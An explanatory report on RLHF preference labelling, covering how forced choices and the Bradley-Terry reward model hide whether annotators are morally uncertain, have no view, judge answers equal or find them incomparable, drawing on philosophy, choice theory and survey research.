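# Moral uncertainty and moral indifference in human feedback data

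## How human feedback becomes a reward, and what an undecided label can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Companies use it to turn a language model, a program that has learned to continue text, into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. The judgments come from annotators, who are mostly paid workers. Most of their comparisons have little to do with morals, but when one does, annotators can be undecided for different reasons. One may have weighed honesty against kindness and been unable to settle between them, while another may never have thought about the question. If the interface makes both of them choose, they may well choose the same answer, and the dataset will then contain two identical records. Whether those records should count equally, and whether anyone could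 tell them apart afterwards, are questions of measurement as well as ethics.

### Collecting the comparisons

Two papers from 2022 describe the procedure in detail. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each request. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so some 33,000 requests produced many more comparisons.

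*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected feedback through conversations. The annotator wrote a message, saw two possible replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and then continued the conversation. In a separate task, annotators tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers largely let the annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

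Both projects let annotators show hesitation but discarded that information before training. OpenAI encouraged annotators to mark answers of similar quality as ties, then dropped the ties. Anthropic had annotators rate how strong each preference was, then discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this scale had eight points and therefore no middle. Other interfaces use five points with a tie in the center. As a result, an undecided annotator's comparison tends to be left out of the training data if the annotator reports the hesitation, but kept if the annotator marks a firm preference anyway.

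Annotators often differ. The contractors in the study by Ouyang and colleagues agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between their annotators and Anthropic's own researchers. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Neither figure separates disagreement between people who hold different views from the choices of people who were undecided. The figures also aren't specific to moral questions, and requests for a moral judgment made up 1.1% of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model training set. But moral considerations also enter comparisons that nobody has framed as moral, and judgments about harm often depend on them.

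Companies publish little about these practices, so it is hard to say how much they are still used. Lambert notes that the balance between human judgments and judgments by other AI systems in the latest models is unknown. People are still involved, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that paid workers do.

### From comparisons to a score

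People can't judge every answer a model produces in training, so developers next build a *reward model* to predict which answers annotators would choose. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. Annotators don't supply these scores, so training has to infer them from the annotators' choices, which requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices.

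The standard assumption is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of answers A and B. Then

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

In *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject, Lambert derives the formula from a simpler idea. Each answer has a positive strength, and the chance that A wins is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The formula follows if each strength is e raised to the power of the answer's score. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives A about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes no prediction.

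For each comparison, the training process uses the reward model's current scores to compute the probability of the annotator's choice, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the error. It then adjusts the model to reduce the error, which widens the score gap in favor of the chosen answer. The less probable the choice was under the current scores, the larger the adjustment. If 60 out of 100 annotators choose A and 40 choose B, the adjustments toward A and B balance when the predicted probability of A is 60%, which happens at a score gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

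Real datasets rarely contain 100 judgments on one pair, so the network has to pool evidence from similar requests. To check the resulting scores, Bai and colleagues grouped unseen comparisons by the gap in score and measured how often annotators had picked the higher-scoring answer. For a reward model trained on helpfulness alone, these rates matched the formula very closely. With harmfulness data mixed in, the model was slightly underconfident. Even when scores accurately predict how often people will choose an answer, they may carry no information about why people choose it.

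### How the score steers training

In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used a common algorithm called proximal policy optimization. They also subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because training on the score alone produces badly written answers that still score well.

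Training can turn a modest lean among annotators into a near-certain preference in the model. If the reward and the penalty are the only terms in the training objective, the best possible model multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 1 and even starting odds, the 60–40 split above would lead to a model that writes A 60% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, which makes the exponent fifty times larger. With the same starting odds, the result is 1.5 to the 50th power, or more than 600 million to one. Actual training stops far short of that optimum but moves in the same direction. If part of the lean came from annotators who had no view, their labels contributed to the model's preference.

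### What the formula assumes about annotators

The Bradley-Terry model makes strong assumptions about people. It has no term for who is choosing, so it assumes that all annotators share one set of scores. It also reduces everything they care about to a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists both points among the model's assumptions and notes that they often fail in practice.

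The formula also has a testable consequence. Suppose a third answer, C, advises telling the truth only if the relative asks. If the odds of A over B are 2 to 1, and those of B over C are 3 to 1, the odds of A over C must be 6 to 1. People's choices may not follow this rule. They may decide one comparison on honesty and the next on kindness, and can even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains. The fitting procedure still gives every answer a score. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that it settles on the Bradley-Terry scores whose predictions are closest, on average, to the real choice frequencies.

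The chance of choosing A and the chance of choosing B always add up to 1, which leaves no probability for undecided annotators who cannot or do not want to say which they prefer. Economists call the corresponding requirement on preferences completeness, meaning that for any two options, a person prefers one or ranks them equal. Completeness is one of the classical axioms that justify representing preferences by a single number. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that human feedback satisfies essentially none of these axioms.

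In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) treat the same worry as a problem of measurement. They argue that the usual pipeline depends on three assumptions: each person has a preference between the answers, the task captures it, and combining many people's labels recovers the true signal. Critics have focused on the third, since people with different values may disagree without anyone being mistaken. If an annotator has no view, the first assumption fails for that person, and there is no preference to combine.

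The model can still be useful despite these limitations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends reading it as a local approximation, in which the score stands for whatever the annotators were responding to. That seems right, and it may be enough when they are choosing between a clear explanation and a muddled one. Problems arise when annotators respond to nothing in the question, or to two things at once.

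### Five annotators and one question

Suppose a user asks whether to tell a dying relative a painful truth about the family. Answer A urges the user to tell, and answer B urges silence. Both are clear and considerate, so they differ only on the moral question. Five annotators compare them in a *forced choice*, meaning each must pick A or B and cannot declare a tie or abstain. The usual instructions don't help much. Bai and colleagues told their annotators that "lying isn't helpful", but that rule concerned the AI's own truthfulness and leaves open whether an honest assistant may advise someone to keep quiet.

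The first annotator is convinced. She has a settled view that dying people have a right to the truth, and she clicks A.

The second annotator is torn between honesty and kindness. He has thought about both and is in *moral uncertainty*, which means that he gives some credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) to each of two or more moral views without being sure which is right. He might put 0.55 on the view that honesty comes first here and 0.45 on the view that kindness does. He is probably also in *inner conflict*, which means that strong considerations pull one person in both directions (psychologists call this ambivalence). The two conditions often occur together but are distinct, since the convinced annotator may feel the pull of kindness very strongly and still have no doubt that honesty comes first.

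The third annotator has never thought about such a question and does not think about it now. She has *no view*, meaning no opinion when asked. Survey researchers call the answers people give in this state non-attitudes. If she had stopped to think, she might have formed a *constructed preference*, one that a person builds on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) report in *Position* that people often form opinions this way when asked for them, though this finding comes from survey research, not studies of AI annotators. A constructed preference can be flimsy, but it responds to something in the question, whereas the third annotator's click may depend only on the position of the button.

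The fourth has considered both answers and concluded that they are equally good. This is *judged equality*, an opinion he would defend against someone who called A clearly better.

The fifth thinks that neither answer is better and that they are not equal either, because telling serves one kind of value and silence another, and no exact rate of exchange exists between them. This is *incomparability*, which philosophers have reasons for distinguishing from equality, and at least one recent technical proposal distinguishes them too. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) extends the Bradley-Terry model with a separate score for incomparability, based on how much the differences between two options vary across several objectives. The variation is large if A is far ahead on honesty and equally far behind on kindness, and zero if A and B are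 level on both, although the average difference across the two objectives is the same in both cases.

The word "indifference" can refer to several of these states. Economists use it to mean judged equality. In everyday speech it means not caring, but any of the five might care a great deal about the dying relative, including the one who has no opinion on what the user should do. In this report's title, "moral indifference" means having no view. Because the word is ambiguous, the rest of the report uses "no view", "judged equality" and "lack of concern" instead.

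### Why the difference matters

All five annotators may click A, and a reader of the data cannot tell from a single click which of them made it. But they differ a good deal in what they could have contributed. The torn annotator could explain the reasons for telling and for staying silent, and probably what would decide between them, such as whether the relative has asked or whether there is still time for a reconciliation. An assistant that learned those conditions could give better advice than one that had learned to prefer A by a small margin. The annotator's click records almost none of this information, but a better question might draw it out.

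The annotator with no view has no reasons to give. If asked for them, she would either construct a new preference, which would not show what she thought when she chose the label, or invent reasons to be polite. Her label has some use to a researcher, because it helps show which questions many people have no view on. But it gives no evidence about whether the user should speak.

Ghafouri and colleagues grant that if an annotator chooses A in 75% of contexts, training on that as a weak preference can be defensible, provided the annotator wavers because legitimate considerations carry different weight in different contexts. They add that Bradley-Terry-type models do not distinguish this annotator from one who has no preference. Collecting more labels from torn annotators could show which considerations move them and how often, but collecting more from annotators without a view would give a more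 precise estimate of something else, perhaps a tendency to click the option on the left.

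## Uncertain, without a view, or judging the options equal

The torn annotator and the annotator with no view both lack a settled answer about the dying relative. Work in epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge and belief, gives reasons to think the two differ in kind, not just in how much they have thought about the question.

### Suspending judgment and never taking up a question

Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, argues that it is far too broad to define suspending judgment about a claim as neither believing nor disbelieving it. Almost everyone lacks a belief about whether Charles de Gaulle walked along the Seine on July 24, 1967, but few of them have suspended judgment about it, because they have never considered the question.

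Suspending judgment also takes more than considering a question and believing neither answer. Friedman imagines two readers who wonder whether her mother was a juror in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. The first realizes at once that she has no evidence, and suspends judgment. The second starts to work it out from what he knows about Friedman, but drops the question when a plumber arrives. Both have considered the question and neither has a belief about the answer, but only the first has taken a position. Friedman concludes that suspending judgment is itself an attitude, a roughly neutral opinion. It need not be perfectly neutral, since a person can lean toward one answer and still be undecided.

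The second reader's situation is probably common in annotation work. An annotator may start to weigh honesty against kindness, notice the time, and click on a response without having decided either that one is better or that the two are equally good.

Other philosophers define these states differently. McGrath distinguishes three ways of being neutral on a question (agnosticism, inquiry and suspension of judgment) and counts only agnosticism as an attitude in the same family as belief. Archer's *The Attitude of Agnosticism* describes agnosticism as the appropriate response when someone has competently considered the evidence and it is insufficient. An annotator who considered the question carelessly for ten seconds would not meet this demanding standard.

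Moral uncertainty concerns which general moral view is correct, whereas the related state of suspended judgment concerns a particular question. An annotator might give equal credence to a view on which honesty matters in itself and a view on which only people's welfare matters, but think that both favor telling in this case. She is uncertain about morality but has no doubt about the label. Another annotator may be sure that only welfare matters but unable to guess whether the news would comfort or devastate the relative. His uncertainty is factual, and a few more details in the user's message might remove it.

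A credence near 0.5 also does not show that someone has suspended judgment. A person who has never considered the question might say "fifty-fifty" if pressed for a number, and so might a hospice chaplain who has thought about it for twenty years. A single new argument would probably change the first person's answer much more than the chaplain's.

### Equal, incomparable or on a par

The annotators who judge the answers equal or incomparable have reached a verdict. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) asks what such verdicts could mean, using hard comparisons such as whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Some philosophers hold that one of them must have been more creative, or both equally so, even if nobody can find out which. Others, including Joseph Raz, hold that in such cases neither is better and they aren't equal, so they can't be compared. A third group holds that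 "more creative" is vague, as "bald" is, and that the pair may be a borderline case.

All these philosophers assume that two things can be compared only if the first is better than, worse than, or equal to the second. Chang rejects this assumption and proposes a fourth relation, *parity*. Two things on a par can be compared, although neither is better and they are not equal.

Chang also insists that every comparison must be made in some respect. Mozart can be better than Michelangelo only at something or by some standard, though the standard may just be a list of everything relevant. Likewise, an annotator asked to pick the "better" answer, with no standard given, may hesitate because she doesn't know what the company wants her to compare, even if her moral views are clear.

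### The small-improvement argument

In 1974, Ronald de Sousa introduced the main argument for thinking that some pairs are neither ranked nor equal. Raz later used it, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to conflicts between moral requirements. Chang's example is a choice between a career in law and one in philosophy, described so that neither seems better. If the lawyer's salary is then raised by $1,000, the new law career is better than the old one, but it does not seem to follow that it is better than the career in philosophy.

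Call the original options A and B, and the improved version of the first A+. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equal options must also be better than the other. A ten-dollar note is worth the same as two fives, so the note plus a penny is worth more than the two fives. In the case of the dying relative, A+ might be the answer that urges telling, with one more useful sentence about how to begin the conversation. An annotator who judged the original answers equal should now choose A+ without hesitation. One who judged them incomparable may well find that the extra sentence doesn't make the choice easier. Small improvements could therefore help test whether annotators see two answers as equal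 or incomparable, in addition to serving as an argument about value.

One can resist the argument by giving up the rule about equals and holding that A equals B, while A+ beats A but not B. This is a serious drawback, because "equal" would then no longer mean that the two options are interchangeable. *Small amendment arguments* shows that the argument is one of three with the same conclusion, and identifies exactly which conditions of rationality each needs.

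Chang gives a second version that doesn't depend on intuitions about any particular pair. With a large enough raise, the law career becomes better than the philosophy career, and with a large enough cut it becomes worse. If a single dollar can never take it from worse to better, then at some salary in between, law is neither better nor worse. The two careers can't be exactly equal at that salary, because then 50 cents more would make law better and 50 cents less would make it worse, so a one-dollar difference would take it from worse to better, contradicting the assumption.

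One objection to this version is that "better" is vague and no particular dollar marks the boundary, just as no particular hair marks the boundary of baldness. Chang argues against this objection at length but admits she knows no quick way to rule it out.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that the options are incomparable, since they might be on a par. Chang defends parity by imagining a row of sculptors from Michelangelo down to the hopeless Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two can be compared. Chang claims that one small change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart can be compared with every sculptor in the row, including Michelangelo.

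Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this reasoning relies on the vagueness of "comparable", much as removing grains one at a time seems to show that a single grain of sand is a heap. *Parity and Comparability* raises the concern that the claim about small changes assumes what it should prove. Both worries seem serious, because anyone who believes in incomparability has to think it begins somewhere along the row.

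Messerli and Reuter tested small-improvement cases on people outside philosophy, though not on AI annotators, and found that parity or rough equality explained the results better than incomparability did. Many philosophers think a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable. On that view, an annotator might be able to justify choosing between two answers that are on a par, but might not if the answers are incomparable. A label doesn't show which of the two the annotator found, and "incomparability" will cover both from now on.

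### Or merely unsure

Donald Regan and Christopher Gowans have objected that the person in a small-improvement case may simply not know which option is better. Suppose the torn annotator thinks that A is either 10 points better than B or 10 points worse, and gives each possibility a 50% chance. An extra sentence worth 1 point changes the possibilities to 11 points better and 9 points worse. The chance that A+ is the better answer is still 50%, so he is as unsure as before. He cannot say that A+ is better than B, but it doesn't follow that A+ *isn't* better, which is what the third step of the argument requires. (Whether he should now choose A+ because its average is higher depends on the rules for acting under moral uncertainty.)

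Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza criticize the use of the small-improvement argument against the requirement that rational preferences be complete. They claim that nobody should accept both of the argument's main premises, because the two conflict. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) replies that changing one premise removes the conflict.

Chang begins answering the charge of ignorance with an example about taste. You sip a sharp coffee and a fragrant tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still no better than the coffee. You are the authority on what tastes better to you, so it is hard to see what you could be ignorant of. Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that your memory of the coffee may fade before you taste the tea. Chang therefore offers a choice between two dresses that hang side by side.

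Few people think they have the same authority over moral questions, so Chang adds a case that doesn't depend on it. A hiring committee compares the philosophical talent shown in two candidates' work. After reading everything and consulting widely, its members conclude that neither has shown more. Chang argues that they have positive evidence for this conclusion and haven't merely failed to find a winner. That seems right as a description of how such cases feel, but it is weaker as evidence that no winner exists, because a careful committee can still miss something.

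The person's attitude to further inquiry, and the result of that inquiry, would distinguish the two readings. Someone who is unsure thinks he may have missed an answer, so he has a reason to ask for time, facts or arguments, whereas someone who judges the options incomparable expects none of these to show that one option is better. If long reflection repeatedly fails to change people's answers, ignorance becomes a less plausible explanation, though it can never be ruled out.

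Formal work makes a similar distinction. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) separates "indecisiveness in beliefs" from "indecisiveness in tastes". *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* distinguishes incomparability caused by incomplete data or an ambiguous request from incomparability caused by a conflict between the options themselves, and models only the second kind.

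Classifying annotators doesn't require settling whether any values really are incomparable. An annotator can sincerely believe that two answers are incomparable even if every pair of answers has a hidden ranking. Her belief might be false, but holding it is different from being unsure which answer is better.

### Telling indifference from indecisiveness by choices alone

Economists have traditionally preferred to infer what people want from their choices rather than from what they say. A single choice between two options can't show whether a person judges them equal, which economists call indifference, or cannot rank them. *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (Danan, 2005) explains that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly only if preferences are assumed to be complete. *Indifference or indecisiveness* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) shows that a pattern of several choices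 can nevertheless distinguish indifference from an inability to rank the options.

In their example, which the blog post *A Madness to Her Method* (2010) retells, Mrs. Watson must choose one item for her two children to share. One child ranks the items y, z, x, and the other ranks them x, y, z. Both prefer y to z, so she never picks z when y is available. The children disagree about x and y, and about x and z, so she flips a coin in those cases.

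She flips a coin between x and y because she prefers neither, but she does not regard them as equal. If two options are equal for a person, that person will choose each of them equally often over any third option. She always chooses y over z, but she chooses x over z only half the time. If her coin flips meant that x was equal to both y and z, then y and z would also be equal, and she would sometimes choose z over y.

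The standard theory rules out this behavior with a consistency axiom. If a person is willing to choose z when x is available, she must also be willing to choose z from any larger set from which she is willing to choose x. Mrs. Watson violates the axiom because she may choose z when only x and z are available, but once y is added she may choose x and will never choose z. Eliaz and Ok replace the axiom with a weaker one that permits her choices.

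The small-improvement argument can be expressed as a pattern of choices. People choose an answer that urges silence and an answer that urges telling equally often. They nearly always choose an improved version of the telling answer over its original, but not over the answer that urges silence. The Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce this pattern. If the two original answers are chosen equally often and the improved answer beats its original 99 times in 100, the formula requires it to beat the answer that urges silence 99 times in 100 as well.

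To find the pattern, a researcher needs at least three options, one of which the person reliably prefers to another. The researcher also needs either repeated choices from the same sets or an interface that lets people select several options at once. Ordinary feedback data has one forced choice per pair, so it includes neither repeated choices nor multiple selections.

Even with suitable data, the method can only rule indifference out. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, stress that passing their test does not establish indifference, because the result depends only on whether a person ever chooses an option, not on how often. Someone who chooses x over y 99% of the time passes, though she probably prefers x and occasionally slips. Anyone who sometimes chooses each option in every set also passes. An annotator with no view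 who clicks at random does this, so the method cannot distinguish her from someone who considers all the answers equally good.

Failing the test is also ambiguous, because Mrs. Watson's pattern could come from incomparable values, uncertainty about which option is better, or a limited ability to notice differences. Ok and Tserenjigmid represent this last case with a threshold below which a person doesn't notice differences. Suppose the threshold is 1 point, and A, B and A+ are worth 0, 0.6 and 1.2. The person notices that A+ is better than A but can't tell B from either, although all three lie on one scale. A larger improvement would help to identify this case. If she can't tell A from B, they are at most 1 point apart, so improving A by more than 2 points must make it noticeably better than B. If the values are incomparable, a much larger improvement might still leave her without a preference.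 This inference assumes that people notice differences between unlike answers as easily as between similar ones, which may be untrue.

*A Madness to Her Method* objects that Mrs. Watson's way of choosing is irrational because a trader could exploit it. She might trade y for x on a coin flip, then x for z on another, and end up with something she likes less than y. She could avoid this if she remembered giving up y and therefore refused z. Even if her way of choosing is irrational, a researcher reading annotation data needs to know whether people choose this way.

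In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) had laboratory subjects choose among pairs of gift cards and let them select more than one pair. Anyone who selected every pair on the menu received one at random, which only a person who judged them all equal would be happy to accept. A later version of the study also let subjects in one treatment avoid or postpone a choice at a small cost, and compared their behavior with utility maximization and two models of incomplete preferences. For about 55% of subjects, one of these three models explained their choices well, but that figure combines the models, so it doesn't show how many subjects had incomplete preferences. The subjects were choosing consumer goods, and moral choices could easily produce more or less indecision.

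McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, studied a moral choice using survey participants instead of AI annotators. They showed participants 15 pairs of patients and asked which patient in each pair should receive a kidney. One group of 60 people had to choose, while another group of 62 could also ask for a coin flip. The second group asked for a coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers. If people asked for a coin flip because they judged the patients equal, and would have chosen at random when forced, about 77% of the first group's choices should have gone to the more popular patient in each pair. The actual figure was 83%. Assuming the groups were otherwise alike, people who would have asked for a coin flip picked the more popular patient roughly 71% of the time when they had to choose.

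Many people who ask for a coin flip therefore seem to lean toward one option. Some may still judge the options equal, since people who consider two patients equal may break ties in a regular way, for instance by favoring the younger one. But the result is evidence against counting every request for a coin flip as half a vote for each side.

### Do the states shade into one another?

Even if these definitions are sound, real people may not fit them neatly. Some annotators have never considered a question and others have considered it for years, but there are also people in between, who gave it two seconds or discussed it once at school. Credences also vary by degree, as does how close two options must be before people call them equal. Friedman's examples show that dropping a question differs from suspending judgment on it, but they don't show how much thought suspending judgment requires.

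The objection is right about the borders, which gives researchers a reason to measure how far someone has considered a question instead of sorting everyone into two categories. But that doesn't mean the states lie along a single line from ignorance to conviction, because the amount of thought and the balance of credence vary separately, as the chaplain's case shows. A person can be completely certain that two answers are equally good, so judging them equal isn't a midpoint between preferring A and preferring B in the way that a 50% credence is. Someone who thinks that moral questions have no true answers is in yet another state. On Friedman's account, she isn't agnostic about them, because agnosticism is a position on which answer is true.

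Asking a question can also change the state that the researcher wants to observe. Friedman's first reader had no view about the juror before the question came up, and a moment later she had suspended judgment. An annotator may go from no view to real uncertainty while reading two answers that argue well for opposite sides. It is therefore essential to say *when* a person had no view. To interpret a label, researchers need to know the annotator's state at the moment of choice, but to learn what the public thought beforehand, they need to know people's state before anyone asked, which they can't learn from the label. Asking doesn't always produce a view, though, even in someone who starts to think about the question, as the plumber's customer shows.

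A harder case is the person who has no view on the dying relative but has firm views on the principles involved. She may be convinced that people have a right to know the truth about their own families, but never have applied this to someone with a week to live. If her principles all point the same way, she can work out an answer when asked, and will probably reach the same one next time. If they conflict, she becomes like the torn annotator once she is asked. It would be misleading to group her with someone who has no principles to draw on, even though both can truthfully say "I've never thought about it". Having no view is therefore always relative to a particular question, and asking about principles may reveal more than repeating the original question.

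People can also withhold an opinion on principle. Friedman considers someone who adopts an agnostic stance on Middle East politics because they think it morally corrupt to hold beliefs about it. McElfresh and colleagues cite research in moral psychology on people who would rather not "play god" and want someone else to take responsibility. An annotator may similarly decline to choose because she has a moral view about who should decide, such as that strangers should stay out of a family's secrets.

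### Having no view and not caring

Lack of concern is easily confused with having no view. Friedman describes a person so afraid of spiders that he refuses to form any belief about whether they see well. He is avoiding the thought and has no interest in the truth, so he isn't agnostic about spider eyesight. An annotator who finds death too upsetting to think about might skip the moral question in the same way, while caring intensely about dying people.

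An annotator may firmly believe that lying to the dying is wrong and still not care whether an AI system advises a stranger to do it. Her label would reflect that belief if she read both answers carefully. Annotators who don't care often give labels that don't reflect a moral view, because they tend to stop thinking early. But paying such an annotator more, or giving her more time, might bring out the opinion she already has, whereas someone who cares but has no view needs a reason to favor one answer.

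## How each state produces a forced choice, and why single labels cannot tell them apart

In a forced choice, an annotator has to pick an answer even if she hasn't decided which is better. Survey researchers have studied how people answer in this situation since the 1960s. Their main accounts disagree about why a person's answer changes when the question is repeated. The person may have no opinion, or may have many relevant thoughts and base the answer on a different one each time. Most of the evidence comes from people answering political questions, not from people annotating data for AI.

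### Answering without an opinion

The best-known account is Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). It used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions up to three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had flipped a coin. Converse estimated from their votes on bills that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have kept their positions.

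Converse found that people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as those in the second did. If people had been changing their minds between interviews, the second should have been the better predictor, because it was closer in time to the third. He concluded that the public consisted of a "hard core" whose opinions never changed and a remainder who answered at random. This model fitted almost perfectly on a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. It fitted the other questions somewhat less well, which Converse attributed to a few people who had really changed sides.

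If the model is right, consistency is weak evidence of conviction. Suppose that 13 of 20 people repeat their earlier answer, and that guessers repeat theirs half the time. Then 6 of the 20 have a stable opinion and 14 are guessing. Seven of the guessers match their earlier answer by luck, so they make up more than half of the 13 consistent people. Even after a third interview, a quarter of the guessers would have given the same answer every time. Converse pointed out that researchers can estimate the number of guessers but cannot identify them individually.

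Badly worded questions could also produce unstable answers. To check this, Converse looked at people who had shown unprompted concern about a topic elsewhere in the interview. Their answers on that topic were much steadier, so the questions worked well enough for people who cared about it.

According to *Other Problems with Polls*, George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether Congress should repeal the "1975 Public Affairs Act". The law did not exist, so respondents could not have had a prior view of it. About a third expressed an opinion for or against. When the researchers offered "no opinion" as an answer, up to 10% still took a side.

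Some of these people may have guessed what such a law would do and judged it on that basis, which would make their answers constructed preferences rather than random choices. The study also can't show how many annotators choose an answer without having a view, because its respondents could say they didn't know. It does show that people will give opinions on a matter they cannot have considered, and that how many do so depends heavily on which answers are offered.

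### Answering from whatever comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, explain the same instability differently. They doubt that most people have ready-made opinions on questions as specific as those in surveys. But they assume that most people are conflicted over most political issues and answer from whatever ideas come to mind at the time. On another day, other ideas may come to mind and lead to the opposite answer. The theory also explains why trivial changes to a questionnaire can shift the results, since an earlier question may affect which ideas come to mind.

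Suppose, in a simple version of this process, that 60% of the considerations the torn annotator could think of favor telling the dying relative the truth. If he follows the first one that occurs to him, he chooses A 60% of the time. If three occur to him independently and he goes with the majority, he chooses A about 65% of the time, and with eleven, about 75%. His choices become more consistent as he thinks longer, although the balance of his considerations stays the same. If that balance is exactly even, he chooses A 50% of the time no matter how long he thinks in this way.

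Converse describes unstable respondents as having nothing to base an answer on, while Zaller and Feldman describe them as having reasons for both answers. Both descriptions may be true, either of different people or of the same person on different questions. Zaller and Feldman's description better fits an annotator who has firm but conflicting principles and has never applied them to a deathbed case.

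### Answering with the least effort

Some people settle for an acceptable answer when finding the best one would be hard work. The psychologist Jon Krosnick calls this *satisficing*. In the milder form, they search their memory incompletely or weigh what they find carelessly. In the stronger form, they skip both steps and choose, for example, the first option that looks reasonable.

Eckman and colleagues argue that the theory should apply to people who label data for AI. Survey respondents take more shortcuts as a questionnaire gets longer, and labelers judge many similar items in a row, often until they decide to stop. Some evidence fits this argument. In one experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, annotators marked tweets as hateful or offensive less often the later the tweets appeared. The decline could come from fatigue or from growing tolerance after reading many hateful tweets,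 and the experiment could not separate the two.

Low effort can affect an annotator in any of the states. The convinced annotator may click before noticing which answer recommends telling, and so give a label that doesn't reflect her view. The torn annotator may stop at his first consideration and so choose less consistently than he would after reflection. The annotator with no view may rely entirely on a shortcut. The annotator who judges the answers equal has less reason to keep thinking, because he thinks neither choice would be a mistake.

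### Four groups and one label each

To see what reaches the dataset, suppose that four groups of 100 people each compare the two answers about the dying relative once:

- In the divided group, 50 people are firmly for A and 50 are firmly for B.
- In the torn group, everyone has evenly balanced considerations and follows whichever comes to mind.
- In the group without a view, everyone guesses.
- In the group that judges the answers equal, everyone also guesses.

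The divided group gives A exactly 50 votes. Each of the others gives it about 50, usually between 40 and 60. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to any group's votes will give the two answers similar scores. The scores are equal at 50–50 and differ by only 0.2 at 55–45. A fifth group, whose members found the answers incomparable and guessed, would produce similar votes.

More labels would not distinguish these populations, because even a million from any of them would only show more precisely that the gap is close to zero. Pukdee and colleagues point out that, in general, comparison data record how often people prefer one answer to the other, whatever process generated the choices. A better algorithm therefore could not extract more information from a single pair.

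Yet the groups call for different responses from a developer. The divided group might need an assistant that recognizes two moral positions, for example, while the group that judges the answers equal would be content with either answer.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove how much a forced choice conceals. They count a response as +1 if the annotator prefers A, −1 if she prefers B, and 0 if she has some other response, such as a tie, a refusal or a judgment of incomparability. When the interface demands a choice, a fair coin turns each 0 into A or B. Three quantities then describe the population:

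- μ is the average response.
- τ is the variance of annotators' personal averages, which measures lasting disagreement between people.
- α is the share of responses that are 0.

The chance that a label favors A is (1 + μ)/2, so enough labels will reveal μ. But the same labels fit every combination of τ and α that satisfies α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

These limits are wide even when the vote is lopsided. Suppose 70% of labels favor A, so μ is 0.4. Out of 100 people, 70 might firmly favor A and 30 firmly favor B. Or only 40 might firmly favor A, while the other 60 have no preference and split evenly by guessing, which would account for all 30 labels for B.

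Saravanan and colleagues also prove that if two populations produce the same labels, any statistical test that uses only those labels must be wrong at least half the time about one of them. The fair coin is an assumption, and real guessers may favor one side. But an unknown bias makes the problem worse because it leaves even the average preference uncertain.

### Asking everyone twice

Now suppose that all 400 people compare the same answers again some weeks later. If a person chooses A with probability p each time, and the first choice doesn't influence the second, the chance of choosing A twice is p² and the chance of choosing B twice is (1 − p)². *Repeat agreement*, the chance that the person gives the same answer both times, is therefore

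p² + (1 − p)²

The value of p is 1 for people firmly for A and 0 for people firmly for B, and repeat agreement is 1 for both groups. For everyone else in the example, p and repeat agreement are both 0.5.

| Group | Share choosing A | Fitted score gap | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly divided | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Torn | about 50% | near 0 | 0.5 |
| No view | about 50% | near 0 | 0.5 |
| Judged equal | about 50% | near 0 | 0.5 |

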